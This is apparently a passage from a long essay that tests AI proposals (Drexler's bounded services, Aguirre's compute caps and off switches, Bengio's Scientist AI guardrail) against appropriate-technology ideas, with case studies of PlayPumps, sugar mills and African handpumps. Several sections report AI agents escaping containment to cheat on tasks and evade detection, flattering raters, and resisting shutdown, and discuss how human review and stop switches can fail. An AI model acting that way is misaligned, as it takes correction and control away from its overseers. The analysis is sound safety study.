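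He also objected to Karnofsky's expectation that AI would naturally develop as a tool, arguing that most software acts without the user's approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without anyone approving the change. Programs make suggestions mainly where human advice is worth the delay.

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had treated the most extreme kind of tool as the whole category. This is a good defence of route planners and many diagnostic aids, but it doesn't extend to the general systems that Karnofsky also had in mind. A better answer to the worry about checking is that people can often test a result even when they can't follow the reasoning behind it. For example, a laboratory can make a protein and see whether it folds as predicted. Testing fails where a trial is expensive or irreversible, as it would be with a plan to reorganise a country's banks.

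Experience with language models has weakened one part of the argument. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion eleven years after the exchange, a commenter recalled an old thought experiment about a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. A robot running a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. Models that learn from human writing interpret ordinary requests with considerable common sense, so developers haven't needed to write out every goal in mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that the same writing is full of people who scheme and deceive, and a model can reproduce that behavior too.

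Events have since supported the second commenter. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. These agents presumably understood their instructions well enough. Bengio traces the behaviour to two stages of training. Models first imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, then learn by trial and error, with developers rewarding them for finishing tasks or pleasing human raters. Flattery earns the same reward as a correct answer if it pleases the raters equally.

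### Broad knowledge and narrow powers

Drexler allows services to act as agents, as long as developers limit each agent's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. For example, self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for cancer biology might run experiments in particular laboratories.

His favourite example is translation. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on it, but the job is only to turn one text into another. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and still be limited in what it does. This matters for users, because a tool that knows little outside its subject would often work poorly.

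Drexler also lists ways to limit, from the outside, a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Developers can restrict the information it receives, make it smaller, train it on a narrow curriculum, or erase what it has retained by restoring an earlier copy.

The bounds are less secure once services work together. Suppose a small business uses one service to find customers, another to write letters and a third to send them. The owner decides what passes from each to the next. If she adds a scaffold, meaning ordinary software that calls the services repeatedly and turns their answers into actions, she has built an agent from three tools. Drexler concedes there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He says researchers need to study how interactions among services could produce agent-like behaviour. He adds that the same services could help someone build a dangerous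 agent on purpose.

Drexler treats approval of tactical decisions differently from approval of strategic ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading happen too fast for people to take part, so competition will push those decisions onto machines. Strategy develops over months or years, which leaves time to compare options. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so leaders have little to gain by giving up the choice. Drexler thinks that even a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and choose by instinct. This seems too optimistic, because whoever determines what goes on the menu has much of the control, and a leader who chooses by instinct from a list that somebody else's software generated has already given up most of the decision.

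Aguirre would limit AI systems according to how many of three properties they combine: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He is least troubled by systems with only one, such as an auction bot that acts independently but only in auctions, or the Go program AlphaGo, which plays brilliantly but can't do anything else. He would take more care with systems that have two, and would prohibit those that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, at least until someone can show how to control them.

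Aguirre would back this up with a cap on computing power, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetical operations for all the computing that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. These limits are crude. He cites image recognition research in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and at that rate a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable systems. A ban on combinations is also hard to apply to a model by itself, because a user can add autonomy later with a scaffold.

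*Engineering the future*, a separately published chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, says that people should be central to what a system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. To the extent that the system acts alone, its developers must supply a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other dangerous industries already publish such figures, for instance the average time between failures.

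A failure rate is useful only if it comes with a unit, such as actions or days. An agent that goes wrong once in a million actions will go wrong about every hundred days if it takes 10,000 actions a day. Users would also need to know what counts as a failure, since a misspelled address and an emptied bank account are both errors.

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will give people a reason to believe the number. Programmers would write software and prove that it has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. When he wrote in 2025, they could do this for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to help them with longer ones. A proof would be much better evidence than a record of good behaviour in tests. However, it would apply to the program as written, and wouldn't show that the person responsible is awake, has the password, or is willing to use it.

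### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the Scientist AI from developing goals during training, which goes further than a rule against acting. They divide the system into three stages: preparing the data, training a predictor, and deciding which predictions to release.

In the first stage, software labels every record as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of computations count as facts. For nearly everything else, the software records who said what and when. If a flat-earth society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the software records as fact only that the society wrote this, and the predictor can assign a very low probability to the claim itself. The labels are meant to make the predictor treat human talk, including talk about goals, as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to copy. The proposal specifies what the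 labelling must achieve but doesn't yet provide a program that does it.

The predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given the data and some initial assumptions. The ideal estimate is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and assumptions. For hard questions, a second component, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

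Training does not reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If depositors read a forecast that a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would therefore favour forecasts that cause bank runs. Bengio and colleagues train only on a fixed set of past data and forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor by comparing how their published forecasts turned out. Later events can enter the data for future training, but only as ordinary observations.

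They express part of this rule as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely in advance, swapping them must not change how training scores a predictor. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot steer the point towards a fixed spot on the right from both sides. They note that such a predictor could still steer the point to the exact centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre where it is.

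The guardrail belongs to the third stage. Designers define a harmful event, H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the two probabilities on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds about 0.69, so the guardrail would block it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1. Going from one in a million to two in a million also adds about 0.69, because the guardrail mostly measures the relative increase in risk rather than its absolute level.

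The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. Training gives each possible predictor an error score, and the authors group predictors with similar scores into bands. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

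probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The overall probability of a dangerous result is an average of the probabilities in each band, weighted by how likely training is to reach that band. No band's probability can exceed C × R, so the average can't either. For example, if one in a billion predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

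The theorem assumes that C exists, and it is reassuring only if C × R is small. Nobody knows the real values of C and R. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that testing could show R to be too large but could not by itself prove it small.

They argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Imagine that the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and that harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If each mistake independently had a one per cent chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is important because one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce the same wrong judgment 10,000 times.

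They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training would favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible and probably the best idea in the proposal. But the argument is theoretical, and no one has yet reported a full-scale Scientist AI on which to test it.

The safety case also needs an assumption about the ideal predictor, because even perfect probabilities may not be enough if many answers are each slightly risky. A hundred answers that each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm would each be allowed under a threshold of 0.5. If the increases added up, they would total 5 and multiply the odds of harm by nearly 150. The authors therefore say that designers must check or assume that the guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use.

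The theorem covers only hidden aims in the predictor. It doesn't cover people misusing a predictor that has no hidden aims, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

Withholding an answer must also be the safer choice. That is a reasonable assumption when someone asks how to make a poison, but a doctor with an unconscious patient may be worse off with no answer than with a doubtful one. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

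### The PlayPump and the choice of purpose

Illich's test is stricter than any of these proposals, because he also asked whether the user had chosen the purpose. Developers define the tasks of Drexler's services, ideally after consulting users. Regulators would enforce Aguirre's limits, and designers choose which harm triggers the Scientist AI's guardrail. All three arrangements could work as intended even if a nurse using the system never wanted it.

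The PlayPump shows how much user control can matter. It was a children's roundabout that pumped groundwater into a raised tank as children spun it, and villagers filled their containers from a tap. In 2006 the American government and private foundations pledged $16.4 million to install PlayPumps in southern Africa. Each one cost about $14,000, roughly four times the price of a conventional handpump.

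The PlayPump's promoters said that one pump could supply 2,500 people. At 15 litres per person a day, that is 37,500 litres. The pump delivered about 1,400 litres an hour in good conditions, and in 2009 the Guardian calculated that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to meet the target. Children don't play on demand, so women often had to push the roundabout, which was harder and less dignified than working a handpump. In some villages the installers had removed a working handpump to make room for the PlayPump.

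The PlayPump would have passed every safety test in the table. It had no goals, it couldn't act unless somebody pushed it, and anyone pushing it could stop. But villagers who stopped had no water, and by most accounts they had little say in whether to have a PlayPump. The donors had chosen it to provide both water and play, but the village needed only water.

Consulting the women who fetched the water might well have prevented the purchase of the pump, because they knew how much water a household used and when. An office that introduces an AI assistant can learn similar things from its staff. If managers want faster replies and the staff want fewer mistakes, an assistant that drafts 300 emails a day will serve the managers, even if employees can easily reject each draft.

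Aguirre's proposal for loyal assistants comes closest to Illich. In the chapter from Keep the Future Human, he argues that AI assistants should have a fiduciary duty to their users, as a lawyer does to a client, and should put users' interests above the provider's. This would rule out an assistant that secretly steers its user towards the provider's products, but it wouldn't help employees whose employer is the client.

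### Two hundred approvals a day

The PlayPump's promoters counted on more than 24 hours of play a day. A company that relies on human approval can similarly overestimate how much time its reviewers have. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one, the review takes ten hours.

A reviewer with only one hour for 200 actions can spend 18 seconds on each, which is enough to read a title and click. She could instead check 20 properly and let the other 180 through. If two actions are harmful and she picks her 20 at random, she will miss both about four times in five. She would do better to spend the hour on the actions that are hardest to undo, as long as the agent doesn't decide which those are.

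Drexler has a partial answer for the development of AI itself. He argues that people slow the work when they take part in each step, but needn't slow it when they set its objectives and monitor it from outside. Monitoring suits problems that build up gradually. It helps less with a single payment to the wrong account, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the report.

The best evidence on what happens to reviewers comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within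 twelve months.

The company came close to its target after ten months. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted AI tools, and the gain grew with use. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and they were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

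The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. Perhaps the AI tools wrote good code and the automated reviewers caught most of the faults, or perhaps some faults hadn't shown up yet, since a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it. But that company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

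### When approval has become a formality

A reviewer may approve a small, correct change without comment, so silence alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading. Stronger warning signs are approvals that take the same few seconds whether the proposal is trivial or dangerous, or months without a refusal. The most direct test is to plant faulty proposals and count how many are approved. A clinic could do this with invented patients and wrong doses.

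*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a different test for companies that develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it. The interview resembles the oral defence of a thesis, and nobody may use AI to answer. Between them, the team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they produced it, and have a good grasp of the main findings. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, since the rest of the industry can't either.

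A team that fails an audit would have to pause the work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases. The threat of an audit might also help, because people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that found this effect, but they have not yet reported a trial of the audits.

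They have good reasons to think that AI companies need them. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was "leading" 26% of its research and development, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the results. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are remarks and self-reports from leading AI companies, so they may not describe other workplaces.

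Reviewers may also lose the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and correcting code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. If this happens over a whole career, a company could still have a person approve every project but eventually have nobody with the skills to judge the work.

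A reviewer who can't follow a program can still run it on a hundred known cases and reject it if it fails, so Bodkin and colleagues go a little too far in calling approval without comprehension meaningless. But tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for, and one reason to have a human reviewer is to notice the others.

A clinic could adapt the audit with little effort. A supervisor would take a nurse away from the screen and ask why the system suggested a certain dose and what would have made her refuse it. The supervisor should also ask what happened the last time somebody refused a suggestion, because a nurse who understands a suggestion may still approve it to avoid twenty minutes of forms.

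### Who can stop it

Stopping a system is simpler than reviewing it, since a person can press a stop button without understanding 200 actions. The system still has to stop when someone presses the button, and the person affected needs access to that button.

Microsoft has drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a file should report that it could not finish, even if it has found an administrator's password. This is the right order of priorities for a tool, and it's notable that a company selling agents put it in writing. However, Microsoft had not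 yet used the draft in training when it appeared, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how models trained on it behave.

A code like this is also only as reliable as the training behind it. Bengio argues that staying in operation helps a system reach almost any other goal, so a system trained to be good at reaching goals may resist shutdown without being told to. The remedy is a switch that works whatever the model does, such as one that cuts the power or revokes the model's access to accounts. Aguirre's proposed proof would be most useful here, applied to the ordinary software around the model, which is far shorter and easier to analyse than the model.

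Aguirre also describes an off switch built into AI chips. Each chip would run only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission. If each licensed amount is small, whoever issues the permission can turn a model off by not renewing it, whereas a system usually runs until someone intervenes. The switch would work even if the model had copied itself to other licensed chips.

Chips that need a licence to run also move control away from the user. Aguirre notes that the company selling the chips would issue the licences by default, though several parties could share this power so that none could act alone. Both the nurses at a clinic and a licence issuer in another country could then switch off the clinic's system. The issuer could protect the public by stopping a dangerous model, but it could also stop a safe one in the middle of a shift because of an unpaid bill.

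## Scale: whether the size and cost fit the user

A clinic that ran a model on its own computer would be less vulnerable to an unpaid bill, but it would first have to buy the computer. Schumacher said the upper limit for the cost of equipment per workplace was "probably" one year of a worker's earnings. He meant this as an average for a whole society, so a few expensive workplaces do no harm if most are cheap. If costs went well above this limit, he expected wealth and power to concentrate among a few people while others drifted to the cities or dropped out of society.

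In a calculation that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reproduces, he also worked out how much India could invest in each new job from its savings. National income was about £15 billion a year, and he thought a country would be lucky to put 5% of it into new workplaces. Over ten years that comes to £7.5 billion, or £150 for each of the 50 million jobs he hoped for.

In a passage quoted in *E.F. Schumacher vs. Liberal Technocrats on Third World Development*, Kaldor supposed that ten times the capital per worker might yield twenty times the output. For the same sum, India could then equip 50 million people at £150 each or 5 million at £1,500. If each of the 50 million produced £100 worth of goods a year, the total would be £5 billion. The 5 million would produce £2,000 each, or £10 billion in total, but the other 45 million people would have no job. Schumacher could have accepted these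 figures and still preferred the first plan, because he doubted that the extra output would reach those 45 million. He wrote that rich provinces rarely subsidise poor ones and more often exploit them.

Schumacher also favoured small units because he thought people can be themselves only in groups small enough for them to understand. *The economics of small* (Kaplinsky, 1990) traces this concern to the Coal Board, which fought miners' claims over a lethal lung disease and won on technicalities, saving £2–3 million. Schumacher concluded that an organisation of that size inevitably stops caring about people. One case can't establish that, and the owner of a small mine might have fought even harder, since paying £3 million would have ruined him.

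### Training, running and breadth

Kaplinsky distinguishes the scale of the product (how many identical items a factory makes before it changes the design), the plant and the firm. For about a century all three grew together. By the 1980s they were diverging in many industries, because flexible machinery made small factories and short runs efficient, while rising research and marketing costs favoured firms big enough to spread them.

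His example is the clothing company Benetton. Independent subcontractors made the clothes in small workshops, but Benetton ran the design computers, the link to the shop tills and the automated warehouse. Between 1978 and 1982 the company went from selling 1.8% of Italy's knitwear and jeans to 6.8%.

AI systems also have three scales: the cost of training, the cost of running, and the breadth of tasks. A system can be large on one and small on another. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 8B, its open-weight model from 2024, took 1.46 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost nearly $3 million at $2 an hour. The model can run on an ordinary laptop, and it is broad enough to attempt a poem, a contract or a short program. AlphaGo was expensive to train and needed a large cluster of machines for its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, but it could only play Go. A spam filter is cheap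 to train and run, and it does one task.

The laptop's owner pays only the running cost, much as Benetton's subcontractors paid only for their workshops. Whoever pays for the training decides what the model learns. But users could jointly pay for training. Kaplinsky describes groups of small Italian firms that shared the costs of design, marketing and research. The average Italian shoe firm had 17 employees, against 110 in Britain, yet Italy was the world's largest net exporter of shoes. A thousand clinics could split a $3 million training bill by paying $3,000 each.

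### What a year's earnings can buy

The main constraint on running a model is usually memory. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the computer has to hold them all:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Eight billion parameters stored at half a byte each need about 4 GB of memory, while a trillion at one byte each need about 1,000 GB. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The computer also needs memory for the text it is working on.

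The table below compares approximate 2025 prices with two annual incomes. The median full-time American worker earned about $62,000. The legal minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was about $1,500 a year.

| Hardware | What it can hold | Price | American worker | Nairobi labourer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laptop | 8 billion parameters at half a byte | $500 | 3 days' pay | 4 months' pay |
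| Gaming graphics card with 32 GB | About 50 billion at half a byte | $2,000, plus a computer | 12 days' pay | 16 months' pay |
| Server with eight H200 chips | A trillion at one byte | $300,000 | Nearly 5 years' pay | 200 years' pay |

The laptop passes Schumacher's test in both America and Nairobi, the server fails in both, and the graphics card passes easily in America but fails in Nairobi. The Nairobi results are a little too strict because they use the minimum wage, and Schumacher had in mind an able industrial worker, who would earn more. But his cost limit covers the whole workplace, including the desk and the roof, and a memory shortage that began in late 2025 has raised some hardware prices.

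If 200 people share the server, the cost per person falls to $1,500, equal to the Nairobi labourer's annual pay. The server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running it all year at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour would add up to about $90 per person. Sharing may also save energy, because a server can process many people's requests together. Appropriate technology groups often missed this kind of trade-off. Kaplinsky (2011), in *"Bottom Of The Pyramid Innovation" And Pro-Poor Growth*, notes that many small-scale, labour-intensive technologies use relatively large amounts of energy, and that the movement damaged its credibility by promising too much.

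### What small models can do

Small models have been catching up with large ones on standard tests after a delay. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Somala and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models anywhere, and found an average delay of about nine months. They cautioned that the delay may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small open models may tune them more closely to the tests.

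OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, runs in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI reported results on common tests similar to those of o3-mini, which it had released that January. On a set of questions about public figures, however, gpt-oss-20b made up answers 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the larger o4-mini. OpenAI attributed this to smaller models knowing less about the world.

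Both small and large models have improved since then, so these scores are out of date. The weakness in factual recall will probably last longer, because a 4 GB file can store only a limited amount of information. A clinic with a small model would do better to give it the relevant page of a drug handbook than to rely on its recall for a dose.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists a small language model among the least problematic systems because it is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He is right about a model that only answers questions, but developers can also build agents from small models. Belcak and colleagues, mostly researchers at Nvidia, recommend this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that an agent mostly repeats a few narrow tasks, and that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with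 70 to 175 billion. They examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests those agents send to large ones.

These are estimates, not trial results, but the general argument is convincing. It means a small model isn't necessarily a bounded one. An agent with the password to a clinic's bank account can empty the account whether its model has 7 billion parameters or a trillion, and a low running cost makes it easier to run a thousand such agents at once. The clinic has to limit what the agent can reach as well as the size of its model.

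### A ceiling on computing power

Aguirre's proposed caps, 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running, would limit size by law. Such a rule is attractive because officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and more computing has generally produced more capable models. Aguirre expects AI to remain an enormous industry under the caps, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised.

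These caps are far above anything Schumacher would have called small. If a chip manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁷ operations cost about $1.4 billion. The running cap would allow about 125 million copies of a model with 8 billion parameters to run at once. Each copy needs roughly 16 billion operations to produce a word or part of a word, so at 50 a second it uses 8 × 10¹¹ operations per second. High caps make sense for Aguirre's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence, but a system within them may still be far too expensive for its users to own.

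Efficiency gains are the main objection to a fixed cap. If the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, as in the image recognition research that Aguirre cites, after five years the same cap allows performance that would have taken 98 times as much computing at the start. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap by 60% every year, to about 10²⁵ operations after five years. That is roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Companies would fight these cuts, and officials would have to enforce them against much smaller and less conspicuous groups of computers.

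The objection is strong against a cap meant to last for decades, but weaker against one meant to gain a few years, because progress is slower when it comes from efficiency alone than when computing also grows. The efficiency gains that erode the cap also let useful models run on cheap laptops, which is partly good news for someone who cares about affordability.

### Sugar, bread and bricks

Kaplinsky's studies of small industry suggest that a small technology can be affordable and productive and still not survive. His most detailed case is sugar. Boiling cane juice turns some of the sugar into a form that won't crystallise, and the hotter the juice, the more sugar is lost. Large mills boil the juice in a vacuum, which lets it boil at a lower temperature, but the sealed equipment is much cheaper per tonne when it is big. By the early 1970s the best size for such a mill was about 5,000 tonnes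 of cane a day. Small plants boil the juice in open pans and crush only 100 to 200 tonnes a day.

A 1980s study for UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, compared making all of India's sugar in 327 medium-sized vacuum mills with making it in 2,682 open-pan plants. The open-pan plants would need about 30% less capital and employ nearly three times as many people, so each job would take about 22,000 rupees of capital instead of 92,000. That is much closer to Schumacher's ceiling but still above it, because 22,000 rupees was probably more than most of those workers earned in a year. The open-pan plants also needed more cane for the same amount of sugar, paid lower wages, and usually ran two twelve-hour shifts, while the vacuum mills ran three eight-hour shifts.

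Experts disagreed about whether to build them. Another UNIDO paper put the open pans' yield at only 6–7% of the cane's weight and recommended them only where people lacked the money or skill for something better. Plants with improved crushers and furnaces were expected to reach about 8.2%, compared with 9.6% for an average vacuum mill in northern India. Kaplinsky calculated in *Appropriate Technology in Sugar Manufacturing* (1986) that the improved plants could just cover their costs at official prices, and would be clearly cheaper than the mills if both had to pay the full cost of replacing their machinery.

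Yet open pans made about 30% of India's sugar and only 1.7% of Kenya's. Kaplinsky attributes much of the difference to policy. The Kenyan state owned most of the large mills and set a sugar price too low to pay for replacing their equipment, so the public covered their losses. Small plants sold at the same price but had to cover their own replacement costs. Foreign governments tied their loans to sales of machinery from their own countries, and many senior officials owned cane land that the large mills farmed for them. Ford and Harris (2023), in *Meta-economics, scale and contemporary social theory*, admire Schumacher's thinking about scale but find him insensitive to global politics, and Kenyan sugar is a good example of the politics he missed.

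The pattern was similar in baking. According to UNIDO, a job in a Kenyan factory bakery required seven times as much capital as one in a bakery with a wood-fired brick oven. The small bakeries also generated the larger surplus, so Kaldor's choice between jobs and output didn't arise. Even so, factory bakeries were spreading in many developing countries. They could supply large cities more easily, and the study suggests that big companies and governments favoured them partly because it is easier to take a share of the profits from one factory than from hundreds of village ovens.

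Small brickworks did better. Another UNIDO study found them resilient in many poor countries, while larger and supposedly more efficient works got into trouble when demand fluctuated. A likely reason is that a big kiln costs its owner money even when nobody is building, whereas a small brickmaker has few expenses in a slack month. A clinic that bought a $300,000 server for occasional use would likewise be paying for equipment that sat idle most of the time.

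AI companies can put small models at the same disadvantage as Kenya's open-pan plants. Investors may cover the losses of a large online service, as Morozov suspected they did for the services behind his language app. A clinic may then pay less for the service than for a laptop model, even if the service costs more to provide. Comparing monthly fees would favour the large system for as long as investors covered its losses.

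A compute cap would work more like India's sugar policy. In 1982 the older Indian mills had to sell 65% of their sugar to the government at less than half the market price, while open-pan plants could sell theirs freely and paid lower duties. Under this protection, the engineer M. K. Garg and others improved the open-pan process between 1978 and 1982. Kaplinsky adds that people had known for almost two decades what needed improving, and that Garg had to overcome opposition from parts of the government. Protection gave the small plants time, but engineers still had to improve the process. The government also weakened its own policy by exempting new and expanded mills from much of the price control for up to eight years. From 2001 to 2010 only about 3% of India's cane went into open-pan sugar, compared with 63% for the mills.

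## Repairability: whether faults can be fixed, and whether anyone will fix them

Up to 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still draw their daily water from handpumps on boreholes, according to MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026) in *Connecting narratives and numbers*. Since the 1980s, engineers have designed many of these pumps so that villagers can mend them, and researchers have inspected them in several countries. Handpumps are therefore the best-documented test of whether people who can repair a tool do so.

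### A pump that villagers could mend

Earlier pumps were hard to keep running. Colin (1999), in *VLOM for Rural Water Supply*, describes heavy colonial-era models that worked for years but needed a government crew when they failed, and most governments couldn't send one reliably. The India Mark II, introduced in 1979, was easier to repair. Villagers did the routine upkeep, local mechanics did harder repairs, and mobile government teams, each responsible for 500 pumps, did the complicated work below ground. This system worked well until there were too many pumps for the mobile teams, and average downtime rose to 45 days.

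The United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank then tried to develop a pump that didn't need the teams. Their design rule, village-level operation and maintenance, had four parts. A village caretaker with minimal skills and a few tools had to be able to maintain the pump easily. Manufacturers had to make it in the country where people used it, mainly so that spare parts would be available. It also had to be robust in field conditions and cost effective. The best-known result was the Afridev, which went into production in Kenya in late 1985. Nobody patented it, so any factory could make it.

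Loughborough University's *VLOM pumps* explains that the rule allowed villagers to manage the maintenance and hire an outsider for the harder repairs.

The early Afridevs were harder to repair than their designers had hoped. In Ethiopia, installers sometimes glued the plastic pipes together, so a caretaker working alone couldn't replace a worn section. Clips that joined the pump rods came off after a few months, and retrieving a fallen rod took a special tool. By the time engineers heard about these faults, the research money had almost run out. Another pump sold under the same label, the WAVIN, broke so often in one part of Guinea-Bissau that people stopped repairing it even when they could get free parts.

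The four parts of the rule could also conflict. In 1994, factories in India and Pakistan were selling Afridevs in Africa for less than African-made ones, so a buyer had to choose between local manufacture and a low price. Thinly populated districts had too few pumps to make stocking parts worthwhile for any shopkeeper.

Some projects still did well. The Karonga project in Malawi supplied 60,000 people with Afridev pumps and spent four years preparing them to look after the pumps. Two years after support ended, 95% of the pumps were working, and villagers had even replaced rods and sections of the main pipe. But they did no preventive maintenance, most pumps lacked at least one of their four essential tools, and the village shops had stopped selling parts. In Inhambane, Mozambique, the charity CARE reported that 97% of its 135 pumps were working and that villagers had done some or all of the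 work in 77% of repairs.

Colin was cautious about such results, because outside managers and generous funding can improve almost any maintenance system. A project in Guinea-Bissau got 90% of its pumps working even though three-quarters were not the village-level type, which suggests that the organisation around a pump matters at least as much as its design. The designers had expected governments to find supporting villagers easier than running a central repair service, but that support took years of training and cost about as much, at least at first.

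### One pump in four

Foster, Furey and colleagues (2019), in *Functionality of handpump water supplies*, collected figures from 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated that the region had about 680,000 handpumps in 2015, of which 175,000, or 26%, were out of order. Replacing those would have cost about $1.5 to $2.5 billion. The estimate is rough because the surveys used different definitions and some covered only part of a country. The number of broken pumps is probably higher, because people forget or dismantle abandoned pumps, and several surveys counted a pump as working if it gave any water at all on the day of the visit.

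A more careful survey in Malawi shows how much that definition matters. Mkandawire, Mwathunga and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of hand pump boreholes functionality in Malawi*, report on 200 boreholes that researchers visited in five districts in 2016:

| Requirement | Share of pumps that met it |
|---|---|
| Gave water on the day | 74% |
| Gave at least 10 litres a minute | 66% |
| Also out of order for less than 30 days in the past year | 55% |
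| Also met World Health Organization standards for water quality | 43% |

The researchers also scored the village arrangements for managing each pump, using 23 questions about money, repairs, leadership and outside support. They rated 86% of the arrangements as functional or highly functional, but found no simple relationship between these scores and the pumps' condition. Of the four areas, affordable maintenance and repair was the best predictor of that condition. Outside support scored much lower than the villages' own efforts, so a village could apparently have a respected committee and honest accounts but nobody to call when the main pipe cracked.

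Some faults could not have been fixed by any committee. For *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa*, MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues (2022) took apart 145 pumps in Ethiopia, Uganda and Malawi. They found corrosion on 53% of the galvanised pipes and damage to 82% of the plastic ones. Almost a fifth of the boreholes were in rock that couldn't supply enough water for a handpump, so new parts would not have helped. They deliberately chose pumps in every state from good to abandoned, so these percentages don't describe African pumps in general.

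The 2026 study used the same fieldwork to examine separately whether a pump fails and how long it then stays broken, which surveys of working pumps combine. Physical and technical conditions, such as the water level and the state of the parts, mostly determined whether a pump had failed in the past year. The total time out of order depended mainly on demand, money and access to spare parts. MacAllister and colleagues also found that ineffective systems of finance and outside support were worse than having no formal system. They don't settle why, but villagers may wait for promised help when they might otherwise have found a mechanic themselves.

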